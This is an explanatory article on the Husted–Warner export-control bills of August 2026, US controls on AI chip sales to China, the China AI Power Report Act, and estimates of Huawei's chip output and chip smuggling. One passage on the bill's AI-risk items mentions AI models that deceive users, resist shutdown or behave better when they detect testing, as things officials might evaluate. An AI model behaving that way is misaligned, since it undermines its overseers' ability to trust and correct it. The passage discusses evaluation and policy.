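# The Husted–Warner export control bills of August 2026

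## The four bills and the export control system they would amend

On 7 August 2026, US senators Jon Husted (Republican, Ohio) and Mark Warner (Democrat, Virginia) introduced four bills on export controls and China's artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities. Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad or to certain foreign users. Since 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's supply of the chips used to train and run the most capable AI models. The bills deal with how the government enforces these controls and what it knows about China's capabilities. They do not address which chips American companies may sell in China.

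- S. 5379, the *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026), would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes, licenses and enforces the rules, employ up to 25 specialists from outside the civil service at a time.
- S. 5380, *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations* (2026), would double from five years to ten the period within which the government must start a civil or criminal case.
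- S. 5381, the *ADVERSARIES Act* (2026), would give BIS 90 days to complete a review of whether American subsidiaries of blacklisted foreign companies can obtain goods that their parents cannot.
- S. 5382, the *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), would require a report to Congress on China's AI capabilities within 180 days of enactment, and another each year for three years after that.

The Senate sent the first three bills to its Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which handles export control law. The legislative trackers PolicySoup, in *S. 5379 (119th)*, and LegiScan, in *Bill Texts*, record these referrals. The China AI Power Report Act went to the Committee on Foreign Relations, according to PolicySoup.

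The sponsors gave their reasons in statements that the Indian news agency IANS reported on 12 August. Husted accused China of a strategy "to steal and exploit" rather than compete, and said the package would improve enforcement and protect American companies from espionage. Warner called the bills "commonsense improvements" that would protect the country's technological lead. The senators' most specific claim, about the time limit, was that Chinese smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute.

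None of the four ideas was new to Congress in August. Members of the House of Representatives had already introduced a companion to each one, a bill on the same matter. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 47 to 0 for the companion to the China AI Power Report Act. It approved the ten-year limit by 44 to 0 in April, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 8202*.

A bill normally goes first to a committee, which can hold hearings, change the text and vote to send it to the full chamber. The Senate and the House must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Bills that have not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

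### The sponsors

Warner sits on the Banking Committee, as his office notes in *Warner, Cramer Introduce Legislation Reauthorizing EXIM for 10 Years* (2026), so he has a vote on three of his four bills before they reach the full Senate. He is also vice chairman of the Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the agencies that follow China's technology. Two and a half weeks before the export control package, he published a wider AI programme, described by his office in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), that also covered AI infrastructure and workers.

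Warner had worked on the licensing system before. In February 2025 he and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill to make BIS tell Congress more about its licensing decisions. According to the release, *Senators Banks and Warner Introduce Bill to Improve Export Control Transparency* (2025), the bill would give Congress the information it needed to judge whether the controls worked. Banks's office complained that BIS disclosed too little about the licences it approved and its reasons for approving them. The House version of the bill became law in August 2025, so Congress has shown that it will pass a reporting requirement on export controls, the least contentious kind of measure in the field.

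Ohio's governor appointed Husted to the Senate in January 2025 to fill the seat JD Vance left to become vice president. Husted did not get a place on the Banking or Foreign Relations committees in the assignments of early 2025.

### How the controls work

The legal basis for the export control system is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress enacted as part of the defence act for fiscal year 2019, as the office of the Pennsylvania Republican Ryan Mackenzie notes in *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026). ECRA authorises the president to control exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between users inside a foreign country. The Commerce Department exercises most of that power through BIS, which sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations.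 BIS deals mainly with "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The State Department runs a separate system for most weapons.

BIS claims authority over many foreign-made products that depend on American technology, software or factory equipment. Nvidia, whose chips dominate AI work, designs them in California, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, but they still fall under the American rules. A Singaporean dealer who sends an Nvidia server on to Shanghai can therefore break US law even if the server never passed through the United States.

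Most exports need no licence. Whether a shipment needs one depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. BIS publishes a list of controlled items with technical descriptions, and the seller must work out which entry, if any, fits the product. If that entry requires a licence for the destination and no exception covers the sale, the seller applies to BIS, naming the goods, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which can recommend approval, approval with conditions or refusal.

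The regulations also set the standard officials use to review license applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives strong grounds for approval. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application without that presumption. Much of the argument over chips for China has been about whether to move a given chip from one standard to the other. BIS can make that change by regulation, without a vote in Congress.

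Two lists add restrictions based on the customer rather than the product. The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US items without a licence, which BIS often refuses. For many listed companies, the requirement covers everything under BIS's jurisdiction, including ordinary goods that other buyers in the same country could get without a licence. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, has been on the list since 2019. The Military End User List names companies that BIS treats as suppliers to foreign militaries, and its licence requirement covers only a specified set of items. BIS does not present this list as complete, so a seller who knows that an unlisted customer serves the Chinese military still needs a licence for those items.

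Violations can lead to two kinds of case. BIS brings civil cases itself, opening each with a charging letter, a formal notice of its allegations. It generally does not have to show that the company knew it was breaking the rules, so careless exporters are liable too. ECRA sets the maximum civil fine at $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An unlicensed sale of $30 million in servers could thus lead to a $60 million fine. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which may do more harm than the fine to a company that depends on foreign trade.

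The Justice Department brings criminal cases and must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused acted wilfully. The maximum penalty is a fine of $1 million per violation and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. The same shipment can lead to both kinds of case, and S. 5380 would extend the deadline for bringing each.

### One order, from seller to buyer

To see where the four bills would affect this system, suppose a Chinese internet company orders 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips, a powerful model from the generation before Nvidia's Blackwell line.

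The seller first finds the chip's entry on the control list and checks the customer against the Entity List and the Military End User List. The chip needs a licence for China, so the seller applies for one. Officials at BIS then have to judge whether the stated use is plausible, how much the chips would add to the buyer's computing capacity, and whether the buyer has links to the military. For this review, the BIS STRENGTH Act would allow BIS to bring in people with "uncommon, special knowledge" that it has struggled to recruit through the civil service. The bill names no occupations and would leave the choice to the head of BIS, though chip engineers are obvious candidates.

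BIS then approves or refuses the licence. None of the four bills bears on the standard it applies.

If BIS refuses, or the company wants a stronger chip for which no licence is available, the company might turn to diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a forbidden user or country, usually through intermediaries. For example, a trading firm in a third country could order the servers, declare that it will use them in its own data centre, and ship them on to China under false papers. Investigators may learn of this only years later, from a customs record or an informant. The government generally cannot bring a case over a shipment made more than six years ago, and S. 5380 would extend that limit to ten years.

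If the Chinese buyer is on the Entity List but owns a company in Texas, that company could also try to buy the chips from an American distributor. A sale between two firms inside the United States is not ordinarily an export, although other provisions can still apply, for example when the seller knows that the chips will later leave the country unlawfully. The ADVERSARIES Act would order BIS to establish whether such affiliates can buy what their parents cannot, and to what extent they do, but it would not forbid the sales. The bill defines affiliates as companies at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed entities.

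The China AI Power Report Act would cover chips already running in data centres, however they were acquired. It would require the government to report the number and type of chips behind the Chinese models that matter most for American security, how the developers acquired them, and from which companies. This information about past sales could change later licensing decisions, but only if officials or legislators chose to act on it.

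### AI chips for China since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS imposed the first broad controls on AI chips for China. The rule required a licence for any chip that had a processing power score of at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, needed a licence because it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

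The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so a company could avoid it by lowering either figure. Nvidia released the A800 for Chinese customers, with the processing power of the A100 but a connection cut to 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar change to the more powerful H100 and sold the result as the H800. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test, kept the limit of 4,800 on processing power, and added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area so that companies could not avoid the limit by using many small, dense chips. The A800 and H800 then needed licences too.

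Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,370. It is slow for training, but its fast memory suits it to running models that are already trained. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell it to China, then three months later assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales.

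A larger change followed in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into a regulation in January 2026. Chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times as much as the H20, and has memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000 and remained subject to a presumption of denial.

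To ship the chips to China, the seller must certify that American customers will not face shortages, and it may ship no more than half the volume it sells in the United States. The buyer must show that it has adequate security procedures and may not put the chips to military use. The chips must first enter the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff and an independent laboratory tests them. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) describes this detour as a deal between Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that angered those in Washington who wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power.

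For months the new policy led to licences but hardly any deliveries. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Washington was meanwhile licensing more buyers (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). Reluctance at BIS does not seem to explain the gap. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

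China also controlled imports of H200 chips, granting permits one at a time. Two weeks after Husted and Warner introduced their bills, James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries under these permits, to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

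Until the autumn of 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in a foreign data centre, as TechSpot explains in *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. BIS moved to close this gap in November. Inquisitr, in *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), describes a licence requirement for chips going to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies in restricted countries. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis describes the rule more broadly, saying that it treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export in itself, so Chinese companies need a licence to rent them in large blocks.

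The two accounts also differ on the date. Inquisitr reports that the Commerce Department imposed the rule on Monday 16 November, while SemiAnalysis dates it to the 19th. Most likely, the department announced the rule first and formally published it later. Counting from the 19th, companies have until 21 December 2026 to complete shipments already on their way, and until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

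On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, Technopolis News reported. Huang, who had argued for years against giving up the Chinese market, had resigned as chief executive the week before.

At the start of December 2026, chip sales to China do not match what the rules allow. The January terms appear to still be in force. Under them, Nvidia may sell the H200 and weaker chips such as the H20 to approved Chinese buyers if it has a licence. H200 sales are also subject to the volume cap, testing and tariff. Blackwell chips remain under a presumption of denial. Whether any H200s are now being shipped depends on Nvidia and Beijing as much as on BIS.

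None of the four Husted–Warner bills changes these terms. They set no performance limit, cap or tariff, and they do not add companies to a list or remove them. Members of Congress who want to change the terms can use other bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Rocco reports in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that these three are to go into the Senate's annual defence bill.

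## The China AI Power Report Act

S. 5382 would give more information to the officials and legislators who decide which chips China can buy. The Secretaries of Commerce and State would submit four reports on China's advanced AI capabilities and supply chains. Within 90 days of submitting each report, they would have to give classified and unclassified briefings to the committees that received it. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the first report would be due 180 days later, on 30 June 2027, and the last in mid-2030.

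The two secretaries would have to consult the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the White House science office. They could also seek help from companies, national laboratories, universities and "relevant media outlets". The bill provides no money for the work and sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

### The sixteen assessments

Each report would contain 16 assessments, which fall into five groups:

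- Five deal with hardware: AI chips, the factories that make logic chips (the kind that perform calculations), the factories that make memory chips, the companies that build chipmaking equipment, and the software that engineers use to design chips.
- Four deal with AI itself and its uses: models, research, applications and humanoid robots.
- Two deal with resources: public and private funding, and China's total computing capacity.
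- Two deal with policy: China's regulation of AI, and its efforts to shape international technical standards.
- Three deal with export controls: Chinese use of computing power abroad, the diversion of American chips to China, and the effectiveness of the controls.

For Chinese AI chips, including those of Huawei and its smaller competitor Cambricon, the report must give processing power, memory, connection speed, size, production method and manufacturing cost. It must also give the number of chips each designer produced in the past year and a projection for the next. Officials would have to assess how well each chip runs models trained on another company's hardware, measured in tokens per second and cost per token. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model processes as one unit.) Many developers build their models on Nvidia chips with Nvidia's software,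 so a Chinese chip with impressive specifications can still be slow or expensive to use if a model needs a lot of adaptation to run on it.

For factories that make logic chips, the report must give monthly capacity for each advanced production process, the share of that capacity used for AI chips, and the yield, which is the proportion of chips that work. Yield can affect an estimate of output more than any other factor. A factory that processes 10,000 silicon wafers a month, with 60 AI chips on each, makes 180,000 working chips at a yield of 30 percent and 300,000 at 50 percent. The report must also list the machines in each factory, their country of origin and the export control rules under which the factory obtained them. Dutch and Japanese companies supply much of the world's chipmaking machinery under their own governments' rules, so American officials could use this list to identify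 which allied controls to discuss.

The diversion assessment is the most directly relevant to enforcement. The secretaries would have to estimate how many controlled American chips have reached mainland China illicitly, by which routes, and through which companies and countries. They would then have to calculate the percentage of China's total computing capacity that those chips provide. A high percentage would strengthen the case for more investigators and longer deadlines for prosecution. Catching more smugglers would make less difference if the percentage were low, since that would suggest China gets most of its capacity by making chips or buying them lawfully.

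Other items are less closely related to export controls. The report must cover the production capacity and prices of Chinese humanoid robot makers, the origin of the robots' motors, sensors and batteries, and whether the robots work autonomously or under a human operator. It must add up AI investment by China's national, provincial and municipal governments, including subsidies for water and energy. It must describe how the Chinese Communist Party uses AI models for surveillance, including of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. The Uyghur Human Rights Project endorses the House version, and its summary of that version in *China AI Power Report Act (H.R.6275)* highlights the surveillance requirement.

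The sixteenth assessment would require the secretaries to tell Congress how effective American export controls have been in restricting China's access to AI technology. They would also have to identify loopholes and recommend legal and administrative changes.

### The items on AI risk

Several parts of the bill concern the dangers of advanced AI, whoever develops it. For each Chinese model that the secretaries consider most relevant to American security, the report must evaluate how well it can conduct advanced cyberattacks, understand biology and virology at an advanced level, and automate or accelerate AI research. The report must also compare these models with the most advanced American ones. A model with expert knowledge of viruses might help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A model that speeds up AI research might help its developer build better models quickly, so a small Chinese lead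 in that ability could soon become a large one.

Some Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Officials must examine these models' files and assess how following the developer's installation instructions affects a user's security. For example, the instructions could include running a program that leaves the computer open to intruders.

The report must also include "a description of the algorithmic alignment training used" for each model. Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, for instance by teaching it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. A description of the training would show what a developer tried, but officials would need separate tests to find out whether it worked. A later item uses "alignment" in a different sense, to mean how closely the models' answers follow party propaganda.

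The assessment of Chinese regulation also covers the party's efforts to avoid being surprised by advances in AI, such as rules that make developers disclose information or hand over models to the government. A further item covers Chinese efforts to assess and reduce threats to national security and public safety, including "efforts to prevent loss of control from autonomous artificial intelligence systems". If the two governments ever negotiated over AI safety, American officials would need to know what Chinese developers already have to do.

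The bill would require officials to evaluate only the three listed abilities. They could also test whether a Chinese model deceives its users, resists being shut down, or behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, but they would not have to. How much they could learn would also depend on their access to the model. They can test an open-weight model on their own computers, as a Commerce Department centre already does with some Chinese models. They can test a closed model only through the developer's own service, and they cannot test an unreleased model at all, although the bill directs them to give priority to important technology "not yet deployed or publicly disclosed".

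### What the public would see

The secretaries would have to submit the report in unclassified form but could add a classified annex. The bill does not require publication, which would depend on the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act, which Congress passed in December 2022. That law requires agencies to send such reports to the Government Publishing Office, which puts them online (Library of Congress, 2024). It covers many mandated reports but not all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Changes to Statutory Process for Reexamination of Congressional Reporting Requirements*.

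Three items must appear in the unclassified part:

- the number of AI chips that leading Chinese producers made in the previous year;
- the number they are likely to make in the next year, and the factories that will make them;
- the extent to which Chinese AI technology, including chips, models, chipmaking equipment and humanoid robots, has spread to other countries, including the United States, and how.

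The production forecast would bear directly on the argument over chip sales. Chris McGuire, a former official quoted in FDD Action's *Support AI Overwatch Act, Other Key National Security Bills at HFAC Markup* (2026), estimated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. FDD Action is an advocacy group allied to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on China. McGuire's comparison depends on a forecast of Chinese production. An official forecast would give both sides a common figure to argue from, and outsiders could check its accuracy a year later.

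The secretaries' duty to publish the three items is "subject to the appropriate treatment of classified information and protection of sources and methods". Sources and methods are the people and techniques that intelligence agencies use to gather information. If the best figure for a factory's output came from an informant inside it, officials could publish a range or a less precise estimate based on other evidence. They could also publish nothing, since the bill does not require them to put a substitute in the unclassified part or explain the omission.

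The list of public items does not include the assessments of diversion, the models' dangerous abilities and the effectiveness of export controls. Officials could move these assessments into the annex wherever they had grounds to classify the contents. Members of the committees that receive the report could still read them, but outside researchers could not check them.

The secretaries would also have to compare China's figures with those of the United States and partner countries, where applicable. Raw chip counts can mislead, because a million chips that are each a fifth as powerful as an American model provide no more total processing power than 200,000 of the American chips. To avoid duplicating work, the secretaries would have to reuse existing assessments and intelligence "to the maximum extent practicable". That would help them meet the 180-day deadline, but officials might just compile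 what agencies already have and leave the gaps unfilled.

### The House version

James Moylan, the Republican delegate from Guam, introduced H.R. 6275 on 21 November 2025 with Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, lists eight sponsors for the House bill, four from each party. The Senate bill has only two sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics in *China AI Power Report Act of 2026* (2026).

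The House bill has the same schedule and the same 16 subjects, mostly in the same words. The main differences between the two texts as introduced are these:

| | S. 5382 | H.R. 6275 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Secretaries of Commerce and State | Secretary of Commerce, consulting the Secretary of State and others |
| Senate committees | Foreign Relations; Banking; Commerce; Intelligence | Banking |
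| House committees | Foreign Affairs; Energy and Commerce; Intelligence | Foreign Affairs |
| Chip designers, factories and equipment makers | Those in China, with the largest named | "Leading" ones in China, with the largest named |
| Briefing for Congress | Within 90 days of submission | No requirement |
| Use of existing government work | As far as practicable | No clause |
| Exception to the three public items | Classified information, sources and methods | No exception |

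The Senate's list of committees is better than the House's, which leaves out both intelligence committees even though much of the evidence would come from intelligence agencies. The benefit of giving the State Department joint responsibility is less certain. Its diplomats know more than Commerce about Chinese standards policy and the spread of Chinese technology abroad, but the two departments would have to agree on every contested number before sending the report.

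Dropping the word "leading" makes the Senate bill harder to carry out. Read literally, it covers every Chinese company that designs AI chips, however small. Officials would probably leave out minor firms by relying on a clause in both bills that requires them to concentrate on technology critical to the most advanced AI systems.

The House bill also opens with a statement of Congress's views, which has no legal effect. It says that export controls must be "dynamic and adaptive" and that Congress needs to stay "fully and currently informed" about China's AI so it can update the law. The Senate bill has no such statement.

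The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 47–0 for the act on 21 January 2026, a week after the administration issued a regulation setting its terms for H200 sales. At the same meeting, the committee approved a bill to restrict chip exports by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had publicly opposed the export bill. Voting for a report did not commit members to a position on chip sales, so those who disagreed about the H200 could all support it. Moylan told the committee that the report would not be "narrowly focused" and would assess China's whole AI ecosystem. In June he offered almost the same text as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

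FDD Action made a fuller case when it endorsed the House bill. In *H.R. 6275, China AI Power Report Act* (2025), it argued that policymakers have to make major export control decisions with inadequate information unless they get a regular, comprehensive assessment. It also expected a shared assessment to help Congress and the executive branch coordinate their policies. This is plausible, but it assumes that the report would be on time, reliable and used.

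### If the report is late or thin

A reporting requirement is legally binding if it is in a statute, but not if it appears only in a committee's report on a bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?*. In practice, Congress has few ways to make an agency comply. Committees can summon officials, senators can delay nominations, and both chambers can withhold money, but these all take political effort that members may prefer to use elsewhere.

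Complaints about late reports date back to at least the early 1980s, when GAO, which audits the government for Congress, recommended a better system for monitoring reports and action to reduce late submissions. It also urged Congress to get better at connecting each report to the policy questions the report was meant to address. Even a report delivered on time may have no effect if no committee is considering the subject when it arrives.

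For *Who is complying with the CMRA?* (2026), the Congressional Data Coalition, a group that works for better public access to legislative data, extracted 3,297 agency reporting requirements from the official House list. It found 1,057 filings in the public collection that the 2022 law created. The difference is not a count of missing reports, because the collection began only in October 2023 and some reports are not yet due. The two lists also have no common reference number for matching a requirement to a filing, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether an agency has complied.

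Congress has had mixed results with earlier reporting requirements on China. Since 2000 the Pentagon has had to report every year on China's armed forces. The law sets a deadline early in the year, but the Pentagon published its 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions in November, October and December. The reports still became a standard source. Because they are annual, readers could follow the Pentagon's estimate of China's nuclear arsenal as it rose from just over 200 warheads in the 2020 edition to more than 600 in the 2024 edition.

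A requirement from 1998 fared much worse at first. Congress ordered the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies operating in the United States, but the Pentagon took more than 21 years to produce the first list, which came in June 2020 after legislators from both parties had pressed for it. Five months later, President Trump banned Americans from investing in the listed companies. The list had a large effect once a president wanted to use it.

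Supporters of S. 5382 can point to its briefing requirement, which would give members a fixed occasion to question officials about weak or missing sections. They can also argue that a late report is better than none, as the Pentagon's reports suggest, but this is less persuasive for AI than for warheads because chips and models change so fast that figures nine months out of date could mislead a licensing official.

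Congress could have written a stronger incentive into the bill. In *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020), the Congressional Research Service notes that some laws require an agency to submit a report before it can act, for example before it waives sanctions or moves money between programmes. A similar clause in this bill might have stopped the Commerce Department from relaxing its chip limits until it had delivered that year's assessment. The bill would probably have lost some support as a result, because it would have restricted chip sales rather than only requesting information.

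### Whether the agencies can get the data

Some of the information is available. Engineers can buy a Chinese chip, open it and measure its components, and officials can download open-weight models. Satellite images show the size of a data centre and often its power supply. Foreign suppliers know which machines they have sold to Chinese factories, and the Commerce Department has its own licensing records.

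Other figures are commercial secrets. Chipmakers have little reason to disclose their yields, and developers often do not publish how much computing power they used to train a model. In the factory example above, if officials knew only that the yield was between 30 and 50 percent, their estimate of output would range from 180,000 to 300,000 chips a month.

For each important model, the report must state how many tokens users worldwide have processed with it, what hardware they used, and what share of all tokens processed globally that represents. This usage is probably impossible to measure, because thousands of organisations can run an open-weight model on their own machines without telling its developer. The secretaries could use samples from cloud companies, but these would not include heavy private use.

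The number of demands adds to the difficulty. The bill lists 14 items for every model covered and 14 classes of chipmaking machine. Staff who try to cover everything in 180 days might produce weak estimates throughout instead of working carefully on chip production, diversion and total capacity, the figures most useful for export policy. The bill helps somewhat by instructing officials to set priorities and allowing them to consult outside experts. Supporters can also argue that the first report need not be perfect, since three more would follow and analysts could improve their methods each time.

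More seriously, the bill does not require the secretaries to give ranges or say how confident they are, as intelligence analysts routinely do. Without this information, legislators could have trouble telling a well-supported count from a guess in the same table. Officials could supply it voluntarily, and Congress could require it by adding one sentence to the bill.

### The Commerce Department's interest in the findings

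The Commerce Department would have to judge how well its own controls work. An official who had approved large chip sales might be reluctant to report that the chips had helped the Chinese military. When Warner and Sen. Jim Banks introduced their licensing transparency bill in 2025, Banks's office said that available data suggested BIS rarely enforced the controls on sensitive technology sales to China.

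Political pressure could affect the estimates in either direction. An administration that wanted to sell more chips could stress China's progress and argue that withholding them had become pointless, or stress China's weakness and argue that the sales posed little danger. An administration that wanted tighter controls could use either finding to argue the opposite. The estimates would limit these arguments only if people outside the department could check them.

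Supporters can answer this objection better with the Senate version than with the House version. The State Department would share responsibility, and both intelligence committees would receive the report, including its classified annex, and could compare it with what the intelligence agencies had told them separately. An independent author, such as GAO, would offer more protection against self-interest, but it would lack the Commerce Department's daily contact with exporters and would need time to build the technical expertise.

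### What publication would tell Beijing

The Chinese government can already find out how many chips its factories make, but an American report would show it how much Washington knows. If the published figure for a secretive factory was close to the truth, Chinese security officials might start looking for the source. If it was badly wrong, they would know that their concealment had worked and might leave the error uncorrected.

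The sections on enforcement carry a more practical risk. Publicly describing how smugglers obtain chips, or loopholes in the regulations, could help other smugglers before BIS closed them. An official American finding that a Huawei chip performs well could also help Huawei sell it abroad.

The bill's defenders can reply that the annex exists for this kind of material, and that the three public items are broad enough to publish without identifying a source. Officials could withhold the details of a smuggling route and still publish an estimate of total diversion. Keeping the production figures secret would also mean that legislators could not debate them in public, and that outside analysts, who may have found a machine purchase or a data centre that the government missed, could not correct them.

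## What is already known about China's chips, computing power and models

Outside analysts already estimate many of the quantities that S. 5382 would require officials to report. The most detailed work dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Some of the estimated ranges are very wide, and an official report would add little unless it narrowed them.

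Most analysts count computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100. The unit doesn't measure memory or software, so it understates the H20, which has fast memory, and probably overstates Huawei's chips, whose software is less mature than Nvidia's.

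### Chips made in China

Huawei is by far the largest Chinese producer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia will sell 5.9 million in 2026. The gap in computing power is much larger. Huawei's 2026 output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent using the high estimate for Huawei and the low one for Nvidia.

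SemiAnalysis projected almost the same number for 2025, 805,000 chips, up from 507,000 in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress a far lower figure in June 2025, saying Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

The figures most likely differ because of where the silicon was made. Each Ascend chip contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Huawei had got around the export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC in Taiwan, and it used dies from that stockpile in 2024 and 2025. If Kessler meant only chips with dies from Chinese factories, his figure and the estimate of 800,000 could both be right.

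Two estimates can also seem to agree when one counts dies and the other counts chips. In September 2025 Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips and up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026*. A 910C has two dies, so those chips alone would use 1.2 million. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips, which also have two dies each, would require about 3 million dies, nearly double Huawei's plan. The estimate does match a later *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

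Epoch AI made its estimate by working out how many chips Huawei could supply with memory. The most powerful AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies and placing them beside the processor. China makes little of it. Epoch AI's total for 2026 has four parts:

- 750,000 chips with a slower, more plentiful kind of memory;
- 430,000 with high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in during 2025;
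- 240,000 with memory from two Chinese makers, CXMT and XMC;
- 80,000 with other smuggled memory.

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Manufacturing yield is a second limit. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's dies on a 7-nanometre process, roughly two generations behind the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. SMIC gets substantially fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does on a comparable process. Turning a wafer into a finished Ascend chip also takes about eight months, compared with about three at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects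 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. An official who knew how many wafers SMIC had started could therefore forecast Huawei's output some months ahead.

Analysts disagree about how much yield still matters. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. It estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year and 60,000 in 2026, and that Ascend production would need at most 20,000 a month. But other companies want the same wafers and memory. Cambricon alone was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

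### American chips diverted to China

Analysts estimate chip smuggling by extrapolating from known cases. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, did this for 2024 by multiplying the likely number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handled. CNAS (2025) estimated a total of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000.

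Two estimates from April 2026 cover the period through the end of 2025. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 193,500 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China and combined them. For chips leaving lawful supply chains, it added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For chips arriving in China, it used the number of grey-market sellers and their volumes, as CNAS had done, which gave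 a median of 700,000.

The detection rate is the largest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 percent of diverted computing power, with a median of 25 percent based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, 300,000 detected H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000 at an 80 percent detection rate and 3 million at a 10 percent rate.

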